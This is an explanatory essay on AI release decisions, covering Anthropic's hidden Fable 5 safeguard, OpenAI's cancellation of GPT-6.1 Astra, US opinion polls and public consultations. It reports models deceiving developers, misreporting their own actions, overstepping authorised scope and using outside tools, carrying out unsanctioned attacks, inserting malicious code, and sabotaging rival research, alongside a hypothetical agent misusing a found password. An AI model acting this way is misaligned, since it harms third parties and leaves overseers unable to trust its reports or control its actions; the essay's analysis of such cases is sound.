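The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert made the most careful version of the complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible limits on hacking and biology frustrating, but thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them and had done so consistently. He objected to Anthropic misleading users. He also asked why, if it took the danger seriously, Anthropic had not built a visible limit for AI research as it had for biology. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted to launch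 quickly, which lends some support to Lambert's suspicion that safety had not come first.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried that the policy would undermine other people's warnings about AI. He wrote that it "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. This harms the public. Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview had depended heavily on outsiders trusting its claims about flaws it couldn't yet describe, and a company that secretly weakens its product is harder to trust.

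Other critics claimed more than the evidence supported. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when helping with AI for Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had aimed the limit at much narrower work and said most coding would be unaffected. But nobody outside the company could check whether the limit sometimes affected medical researchers, because those researchers would not have known it was being applied to them.

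Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed the opposite rule, under which everyone except the leading company could use that company's top model to advance the frontier. He argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a company in second place could use the model to overtake the leader, and the frontier would move each time this happened. Howard's objection is stronger as a point about power. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of Fable 5 adds to it. Anthropic answers that it has better safeguards than others, which may be true, but this is the company's assessment of itself.

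The secrecy also made a safety problem harder to spot. In the same system card, Anthropic lists ways a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could do serious damage, including undermining research at other AI companies. A customer at such a company who received strangely poor work from Fable 5 could not have told whether the cause was sabotage by the model, the hidden safeguard or an ordinary mistake.

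Stratechery's criticism is broader. Its author doesn't object to Anthropic's reluctance to help competitors. But the US Department of Defense had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the author thinks the hidden limit confirmed some of the critics' worst fears by showing that Anthropic could and would silently alter its models to serve its policy preferences. The hidden limit applied only to AI development, and Anthropic disclosed it. Still, a hospital or ministry that buys the model has to consider what the company might do next time, and it can't test for a limit designed to go unnoticed.

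### What Anthropic changed

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It announced that it would make the safeguard visible, but it did not lift the restriction.

| | At launch | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens to a flagged request** | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability | In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers. For customers' own software, Anthropic by default blocks the request |
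| **What the user is told** | Nothing | Which model answered, or why Anthropic refused |
| **What work the limit targets** | Frontier LLM development | The same |
| **Honest requests caught by mistake** | Very few, according to Anthropic | Possibly more, at least at first |

Anthropic acknowledged the drawback in the last row. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that trigger a safeguard, while the company refined the system. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and wide coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and would work on precision later. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade under one of the other visible safeguards, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards. By September, Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1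 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but still blocked some harmless uses.

Anthropic's reversal did more to satisfy critics of the secrecy than critics of the limit itself. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original policy a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours. Lambert credited the company for moving quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

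The episode shows that public criticism can hold a developer to account quickly, without a regulator or a vote. But these critics had unusual advantages. They could understand a technical passage in a very long document, many had large audiences, and Anthropic wanted their business and good opinion. A patient whose hospital is left out of a restricted release has none of these advantages.

### OpenAI's summer of pauses

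OpenAI had slowed down several times before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It first halted training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and used the time to strengthen its internal safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The company had learned of the break-in a week after it happened, so it increased its monitoring of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also isolated its test environments more thoroughly and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

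A second slowdown, over the first Astra model, came on 7 August. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market for the same reason in April, but that model was already finished.

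These measures delayed the model's release but did not prevent it. GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity, went on sale on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% increase in computing needs for its new safety monitoring. The company was also under political pressure, as fifteen state attorneys general had ordered it to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 September, the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models amid mounting reports of agents going rogue.

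### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The cancellation became public a day later, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

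Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). The first was alignment, or how well the model adheres to what people want from it, and the new model was more prone to deception. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The new model would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, says the two tests covered authorised scope and how the model reported its own actions.

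The two faults are worse together. Suppose a manager asks an agent to complete a spreadsheet of travel costs. The agent finds a password in her email, uses it to open the payroll system and copies the missing figures. If it tells her, she can change the password and tighten its permissions. If it reports that it used only the spreadsheet, she won't know to do either and will probably give it a bigger job. The model's main attraction was that it could work unsupervised, and these faults would have mattered most in that kind of work.

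OpenAI cancelled less than the headlines implied, because it plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model while it works on the faults. Reece's word "delayed" is therefore about as accurate as "cancelled". The next day OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a much lower price, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. The decision left OpenAI without its best new product just before its annual developer conference, but OpenAI did not lose its whole investment.

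### How people responded

Experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but disliked having to rely on the company to make it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. He also wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached its decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point, and that the more AI companies talked about it, the less changed. He wanted enforceable rules led by governments.

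Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a good defence of OpenAI's choice, but it also shows that AI lacked the government safety standards and recall powers that apply to brakes. Baronchelli accepted that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

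Some users were less pleased and promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Reece, a software developer, expected the news to disappoint people who were already tempted to switch to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by its price and quality. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to the talk of safety problems, and linked to a report of falling Asian chip stocks. If so, the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising a model too powerful to sell looks weaker here than it might elsewhere. Saying that a model deceives people and exceeds its permissions is also a poor way to promote a product that businesses are supposed to trust with their files.

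Approval of the cancellation should not extend to GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. A rule against releasing a model that is worse than the last one offers little protection if the last one was not safe enough. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, said it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

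### Right decision, wrong decider?

Jackson, writing for the AI publication Transformer, thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He says that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to keep its models from attacking outside organisations, and that when its agents got into Australian government medical data, it seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. He adds that any company has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market, and that if OpenAI holds back, its rivals may see an opportunity, particularly those that are behind. He therefore wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

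A reader who signs as "L." replied under the article that because OpenAI had created the model, "they are the only ones who can decide to not release it." A landowner could make the same argument for refusing to sell. The argument is right about decisions not to release a model, and giving a government the power to force a release would be a strange way to address recklessness.

But Jackson's reasons all concern decisions to release. Commercial pressure, careless security and ambitious rivals make a company more likely to launch a dangerous model, and they are not reasons to distrust a cancellation. If anything, a company deserves more trust when it decides against its own financial interest. His proposal is also compatible with L.'s principle. If a launch needed approval from both the developer and a regulator, the developer could still refuse to launch but could no longer go ahead alone.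 This rule could have changed what happened to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but not what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI would never have applied for approval to launch it.

L.'s principle has another gap, because the right to keep a product off the market does not include a right to run it in ways that endanger other people's computers. OpenAI declined to sell GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the underlying system and went on developing it. The model that had a key role in the Hugging Face break-in was also unreleased. As Jackson points out, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it will fix GPT-6.1's faults without another breach. An outside inspector could therefore still have been useful after the cancellation, such as by checking what the model could reach from inside the company and whether the repairs had worked. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed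 a fault does not necessarily remove the fault.

### Could both companies have been open about it?

The publicity test is whether a policy could still work if everyone knew about it and the reasons for it. For Fable 5's safeguard, the result is surprisingly close. Anthropic announced the policy and kept secret only the occasions when the safeguard applied, as police do with the dates of their raids. Publicity would not have made the safeguard technically ineffective, because a rival who knew about it would still have had trouble telling when it was active.

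The comparison with the raid fails, though, because people who have been raided find out, whereas Fable 5's users would never have known that the limit had affected them. Once they knew about the policy, every disappointing answer on a technical subject became suspect, even for the great majority whom the limit never affected. Publicity therefore spread the harm well beyond the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic had counted.

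The policy lasted less than two days once it was widely known. On David Luban's version of the test, this counts against the policy only if the resistance had some moral justification. Customers clearly had one, since they were paying twice the price of Opus for work that Anthropic had secretly made worse. A rival's annoyance at losing free help with its own product would not be enough. The visible version passes the test more easily because everyone can know that Anthropic sends these requests to Opus 4.8, and people who dislike the policy can plan around it.

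Disclosure on page 13 also doesn't serve the purpose of the test. A policy is hardly open if most of the people it affects would learn of it only from someone else's social media post. Anthropic could have added a sentence about the limit to its launch announcement, next to the visible limits. If it expected that sentence to cause trouble, it had reason to doubt the policy.

As OpenAI described it, the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra easily passes the test of whether a company could announce its rule to anyone. The rule was not to release a model that is more deceptive than the last one and oversteps its permissions more often. Customers complained, and the decision stood. However, almost any refusal to sell would pass this test, including one with worse motives, and OpenAI stated its rule only vaguely. Barez noted that it had not publicly defined staying within scope and authorisation,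 and outsiders can learn very little from "the bar" without the scores and the pass mark. If OpenAI published both, people could check whether it applied the same bar to GPT-6 Astra and whether it lowers the bar for the next version.

### Whom should Anthropic have asked?

Consultation would probably have caught the Fable 5 error, because researchers raised the objection within hours of reading the passage. Anthropic then changed course without citing any new evidence about the risk, the safeguard or its competitors. It had learned how people felt about being misled, which it could have learned by consulting them in May.

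Anthropic consulted Claude models while developing the safeguard. It gave them internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, partly to find out whether it went against Mythos 5's preferences. The model raised several concerns, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by launch. In its apology and its explanation of the change, Anthropic mentions no similar conversation with the researchers whose work the safeguard would weaken.

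Consulting a dozen people might have been enough: academics who test models, builders of open models such as Lambert, safety researchers who shared Anthropic's worry about the pace of development, and a few business customers who depend on the model's answers. The group should also have included someone from a competing start-up, who would have had the most to lose. Sissela Bok's advice to test one's reasons on people of different allegiances fits this case almost exactly. Confidentiality was not much of an obstacle, since Anthropic was going to publish the policy anyway. The conversations would have taken a few days. If that was too long, the company could have launched with a broad, visible limit, as it ended up doing.

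Asking the general public would have been a less reliable way to find the problem. A citizens' panel would probably have objected to the secrecy if told about it, because people don't need technical knowledge to dislike secretly being given a worse product. But pollsters in a hurry might well have asked whether Anthropic should stop its AI from helping rivals build dangerous systems, and most people would have said yes. A random panel might also have included nobody who could say how the limit would affect real work. Even if one adult in a thousand did frontier AI research, far more than actually do, a random group of 500 would have a 61% chance of including none of them (0.999^500).

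The researchers would have been worse judges of the restriction itself. Many of them wanted Anthropic to drop it, and they had an obvious interest in getting full use of the best model available, while Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping the restriction. When a company decides whether to hold back help with AI research to slow a race it is also running, it is deciding how much risk other people should bear, and neither side of the June argument could decide that for them.

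## What do opinion polls say, and can they settle a release decision?

Polling is the cheapest way to ask the public about AI, and the results of American polls from 2025 and 2026 are mostly consistent. Majorities think AI is developing too fast, want more regulation, and say they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. The polls are much less useful for deciding about a particular model, because their questions rarely describe the downsides of caution or what would happen without it. They also sampled only Americans, and a release can affect people anywhere.

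### Majorities for slowing and regulating AI

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites two polls. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin summarises the questions but does not give their full wording, the sample sizes or a breakdown by party, beyond saying that the 86% came from across the political spectrum. The *Journal* poll's question about a pause also seems to combine two proposals, so someone who opposes a local data centre could support the pause without having any view on frontier models.

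AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

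The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research group that often polls on AI policy, asked more specific questions in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most advanced models before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

Majorities in both parties usually support such measures, but the gap between the parties depends on the question. It was widest when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, perhaps because answering also meant judging the Republican administration. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but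 They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Republicans had become more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that it would. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, yet majorities of both still wanted strict regulation.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
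| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | – | 54% |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers University) | 62% | – | 57% |
| Review before release should be compulsory, not voluntary (AI Policy Institute) | 70% | 62% | 62% |

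### A pause instead of what?

The *Journal*'s 63% is close to what other pollsters have found. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven.

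The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) suggests that these majorities may depend on the alternative a poll offers. Two of its questions gave almost identical descriptions of a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, to last until research had shown that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

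These answers may be consistent, because most people seem to have ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A pollster who asks only whether people support a pause leaves them to imagine the alternative, and many will choose the pause if they imagine companies carrying on without any rules. The Future of Life Institute's results fit this explanation, because nearly three-quarters of its respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

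AIPI found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safety standards. Letting people decline to take a side also changes the result. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll in which 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, 16% opposed one, 27% were neutral and 8% didn't know.

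If a developer could realistically release a model with safeguards, it therefore can't cite support for a pause as evidence that the public wants the model withheld. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards. AIPI's respondents might well have preferred that to a ban, although the safeguards they were offered were compulsory and Anthropic chose its own.

### Sampling error and wording

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which measures how far a result might be off because they questioned a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

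1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, it is 3.1 percentage points, the figure Napolitan News Service (2026) gives for its March survey of 1,000 registered voters. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would come within 3.1 points of the true figure. The size of the country hardly affects the margin. To halve it, the pollster would need to survey four times as many people.

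Pollsters give extra weight to groups that are under-represented among their respondents, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.5 points for 1,330 adults, where the formula for a simple random sample gives 2.7. AIPI reports 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, but it recruited them from online panels that people choose to join, and a margin of error doesn't measure how much those volunteers differ from everyone else.

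Even a margin of 4.2 points is small compared with the 42-point difference in support for AIPI's ban. Pollsters can also get very different answers to questions that seem similar. In a Harvard poll, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency. Both results could be accurate, because people can support an agency when a pollster proposes one and still trust other bodies more. The word "bipartisan" may also have raised support in the Harvard poll.

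Polls on the pace of AI vary too. An Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. A January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, published by the campaign group Climate Power (2026), found that 57% thought so and 15% were not sure. In September, the same month as AP-NORC's 64% result, another poll found that half of registered voters thought so, according to Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*. The polls differed in wording, respondents and date, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed to the variation in results.

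A survey experiment can isolate the effect of wording by randomly giving people different versions of a question. AIPI compared versions, but the same people appear to have answered all of them, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. With 1,000 people split evenly and at random between two versions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a much weaker effect than the one AIPI found.

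AIPI included counterarguments in many of its questions. For example, it told respondents that critics thought government testing of advanced models could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI development. 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. This was the lowest support among the eight results on federal oversight, and the highest was 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. A majority therefore still supported testing after a sentence of criticism, though respondents would hear much more than that in a deliberative poll.

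### Opinions about unfamiliar questions

Many respondents know little about what they are judging. In Annenberg's survey, 22% of adults had heard little or nothing about AI, and Rutgers found that people's knowledge of AI didn't match their own estimate of it. The Rainey Center, a policy research organisation, asked voters about a voluntary industry pledge on data centres. Only 9% had heard that companies had signed it, but 61% wanted Congress to make it binding and 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 67% gave an opinion on a pledge that was new to them.

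Those opinions still have some value, because a person can sensibly prefer binding promises to voluntary ones without having read this pledge. But she can't tell the pollster whether the pledge is well designed, and she may change her mind when she learns more.

People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially if they don't hear the other side. AIPI's highest figures came from questions of this kind: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The proposals may have been popular, but respondents also had little reason to disagree, because AIPI did not say how an off switch would work or what it would cost.

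People can support conflicting goals when a poll question doesn't mention the trade-offs. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to promoting innovation. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, reports in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) that 76% of adults thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Taken literally, this rule could keep every frontier model off the market, since no set of tests can prove that a model is safe. Most respondents probably had a less demanding standard in mind, but their answers don't show how much less demanding.

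Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, slower development, which makes the 86% more informative. However, slower development is not much of a drawback to the many Americans who already think AI is developing too fast, and may even be a benefit to them. A harder test would be to ask whether they would support the standards if these delayed a cancer treatment by a year. A 2025 Harris poll came closer to this. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that meant making mistakes.

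Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them. Austin thinks the vast majority would refuse that trade. The Harris result gives this claim some support, but most polls cover the harms without specifying which benefits people would have to give up, so they can't show how many would refuse.

It is also unclear how much people care. In May 2026, nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when Navigator Research asked people in August to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 11% included AI. The share rose rapidly to 21% in October, but was still far below the 61% for inflation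 and the cost of living. AI also came last of 13 issues in the poll Gold describes. Politicians may risk little by ignoring a majority view that few people vote on, and a company may risk even less.

### Whom people trust to decide

When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI, respondents tend to prefer independent experts or government to AI companies. In Navigator Research's survey, 48% included independent experts outside government and industry among their three choices, 21% included AI companies, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Voters polled by AIPI preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, even though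 the question included the argument that companies understand the technology best.

Distrust of the companies' motives may explain some of this. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, but 71% thought they were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, so many people must believe both. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, though that question covered businesses in general, not just frontier model developers.

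Politicians are not clearly a popular alternative. Only 31% of AP-NORC's respondents approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but that there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

Gold describes the poll closest to the question of public authority, a survey of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Gold reports that voters of both parties wanted AI's future to be up to ordinary Americans, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". If the questionnaire put the choice in those terms, the wording would have favoured that answer. The result also doesn't show that people want to be consulted about individual models.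 They could want public control over AI's general direction and still prefer to leave each release to independent experts, as Navigator Research's results suggest.

One poll asked about something close to authorization. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported mandatory safety measures combined with approval from a government board before companies could deploy advanced models. Only 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. This is good evidence against leaving companies completely free to release what they like. It is weaker evidence for the board itself, because the question combined the board with the safety measures and the main alternative was neither.

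### What a useful poll would ask

None of the questions above named a model that a company had withheld or restricted. AIPI's report mentioned Claude Mythos Preview as background, but its poll asked voters about rules for advanced models in general. People's general worries about AI don't directly show what they would want in a case like Mythos Preview's. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Someone with that fear could want Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from everyone, or could want their own hospital to get access first.

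A poll about a real decision would need to offer the choices that the developer actually faced, with the main drawback of each. For a model that finds flaws in hospital software, the options might be:

- **Sell it to everyone now**, with safeguards that block most attackers but not all.
- **Give it for six months to 40 firms that can repair hospital software**, while hospitals that rely on other firms wait.
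- **Keep it from everyone**, although a rival may release a similar model within a year.
- **Don't know.**

The pollster should state the chance of harm if anyone has a decent estimate, and say so if nobody does. Critics of the company should help write the question. The sample should include extra people from the groups with the most at stake. If one person in twenty depends on a hospital that would have to wait for the model, an ordinary sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 14 percentage points.

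A poll should test people's views of a restriction separately from their views of who should decide on it. It could describe the same six-month restriction to everyone, but tell a random half of the sample that the company had chosen it alone and the other half that a regulator had approved it. If 70% accepted the restriction in both groups, the decision-maker would seem to matter little. If 70% accepted it with the regulator's approval but only 45% without, some people would be objecting to the company acting alone rather than to the restriction. This would measure the company's descriptive legitimacy (whether people accept its authority to decide), but not its normative legitimacy (whether it should have that authority).

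Even a good poll could go out of date while the model is still in use. Napolitan News Service found that in July 2025 the share of voters who called AI programs good for America was 20 points higher than the share who called them bad. By March 2026, the two shares were equal at 39%. A developer that relied on a poll taken before a serious incident might be acting on opinions that people no longer held.

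A poll like this could still change a decision. If 80% of people opposed a release after hearing its benefits, the developer would need a strong justification for going ahead. A 52% to 48% split would mainly show that the public was divided. Neither result would settle whether the people most at risk had a good objection.

### Does support for regulation cover a company acting alone?

A developer can't claim the 66% who favor more regulation as support for its own decisions, because people who want the government to regulate AI may disagree about whether a company should hold back a dangerous model. Some may approve because they want someone to be careful and the government hasn't acted, while others may object because they don't think the company should have that much power.

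The polls offer some indirect support for restraint. When the Harris poll's respondents were asked specifically about companies, few wanted them to hurry. The Rainey Center's respondents mostly wanted to make a voluntary pledge binding, which suggests that they thought it too weak, not that they minded companies making promises. People who want a law that stops dangerous releases would have little reason to object when a company decides against one. Most of these respondents would probably accept a decision like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

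Support for a careful approach doesn't imply a view on who should get a restricted model, such as whether a bank should get Mythos Preview before a water company, or on whether Anthropic should make that choice. It also doesn't imply support for hidden limits like Fable 5's, since a voter can want companies to be careful without wanting them to conceal what they are doing.

Support for regulation counts most clearly against a company that releases a risky model on its own authority. Most of AIPI's respondents wanted compulsory review before release, and they preferred that the government set the standards and check compliance. A developer that releases a model after only its own staff have judged it safe enough is doing what these voters wanted to prevent, even if they would be glad to use the model.

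## What have AI companies asked the public, and did the answers change anything?

Since 2023, AI companies have run or paid for several public consultations. The main ones asked how a model should behave or which risks matter most, and none asked whether a company should release a particular model. The answers led OpenAI to revise some of its written rules and Anthropic to train an experimental model on principles that members of the public had proposed, though the companies always kept the final say.

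| Exercise | Who ran or paid for it | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prioritisation, 2023 | The Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI | 1,000 Americans | Which concerns about AI matter most |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
| Democratic Inputs grants, 2023–24 | OpenAI | At least 500 people for each of ten teams, under the grant terms | Rules for AI behaviour |
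| Community Forums, over about two years to 2025 | Meta and Stanford University | 1,500 people from six countries | Chatbots and AI agents |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of several answers a chatbot should give |
| Industry-wide forum, from autumn 2025 | Stanford, with several technology companies | Members of the public | AI agents |

### Which risks worry people?

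The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) develops ways for the public to help govern new technology. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience" for CIP's 2023 exercise, meaning it would meet some of the participants, consider the findings and respond to them, but it did not promise to act on them.

For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked participants what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Participants chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, but participants wrote all of the top five. The top statement was that people should fully understand these systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The second called for sufficient regulation, and the last was in favor of scrapping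 regulation and letting AI "run wild".

CIP wanted to know which risks researchers should build tests for. Participants cared more about good oversight than about any particular risk, so many of CIP's recommendations went beyond testing. A fixed list of answers would have missed the five most popular statements, which is a good reason to let people add their own.

A ranking shows only which statements people prefer to others. CIP concluded that participants "categorically reject" unregulated AI, but a statement can finish last even if people like it only slightly less than the other 135. CIP's conclusion is still plausible because opinion polls show large majorities for regulation.

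Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has stopped people from memorising routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT. CIP recommended, among other things, that companies monitor a model's effects after release, show that they enforce their own rules on misuse, and create lasting forums for public input. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing. In the rest of its reply, OpenAI mostly described work it was already doing and named no decision that the participants had changed.

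### From 1,127 statements to a trained model

Anthropic's experiment with CIP went further, because the researchers trained a model on the result. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, the "constitution", and the developer trains the final model on these comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of the paid raters developers otherwise rely on.

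Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the public's views into a model:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements, to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
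3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report crimes. This left 275.
4. They ranked the remaining statements by how well different groups of participants liked them, and kept the best until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as principles.
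6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, then compared the two.

The fourth step did more than count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, with A almost twice as large as B. A statement's score was the estimated chance that a random member of group A agreed with it, multiplied by the same chance for group B:

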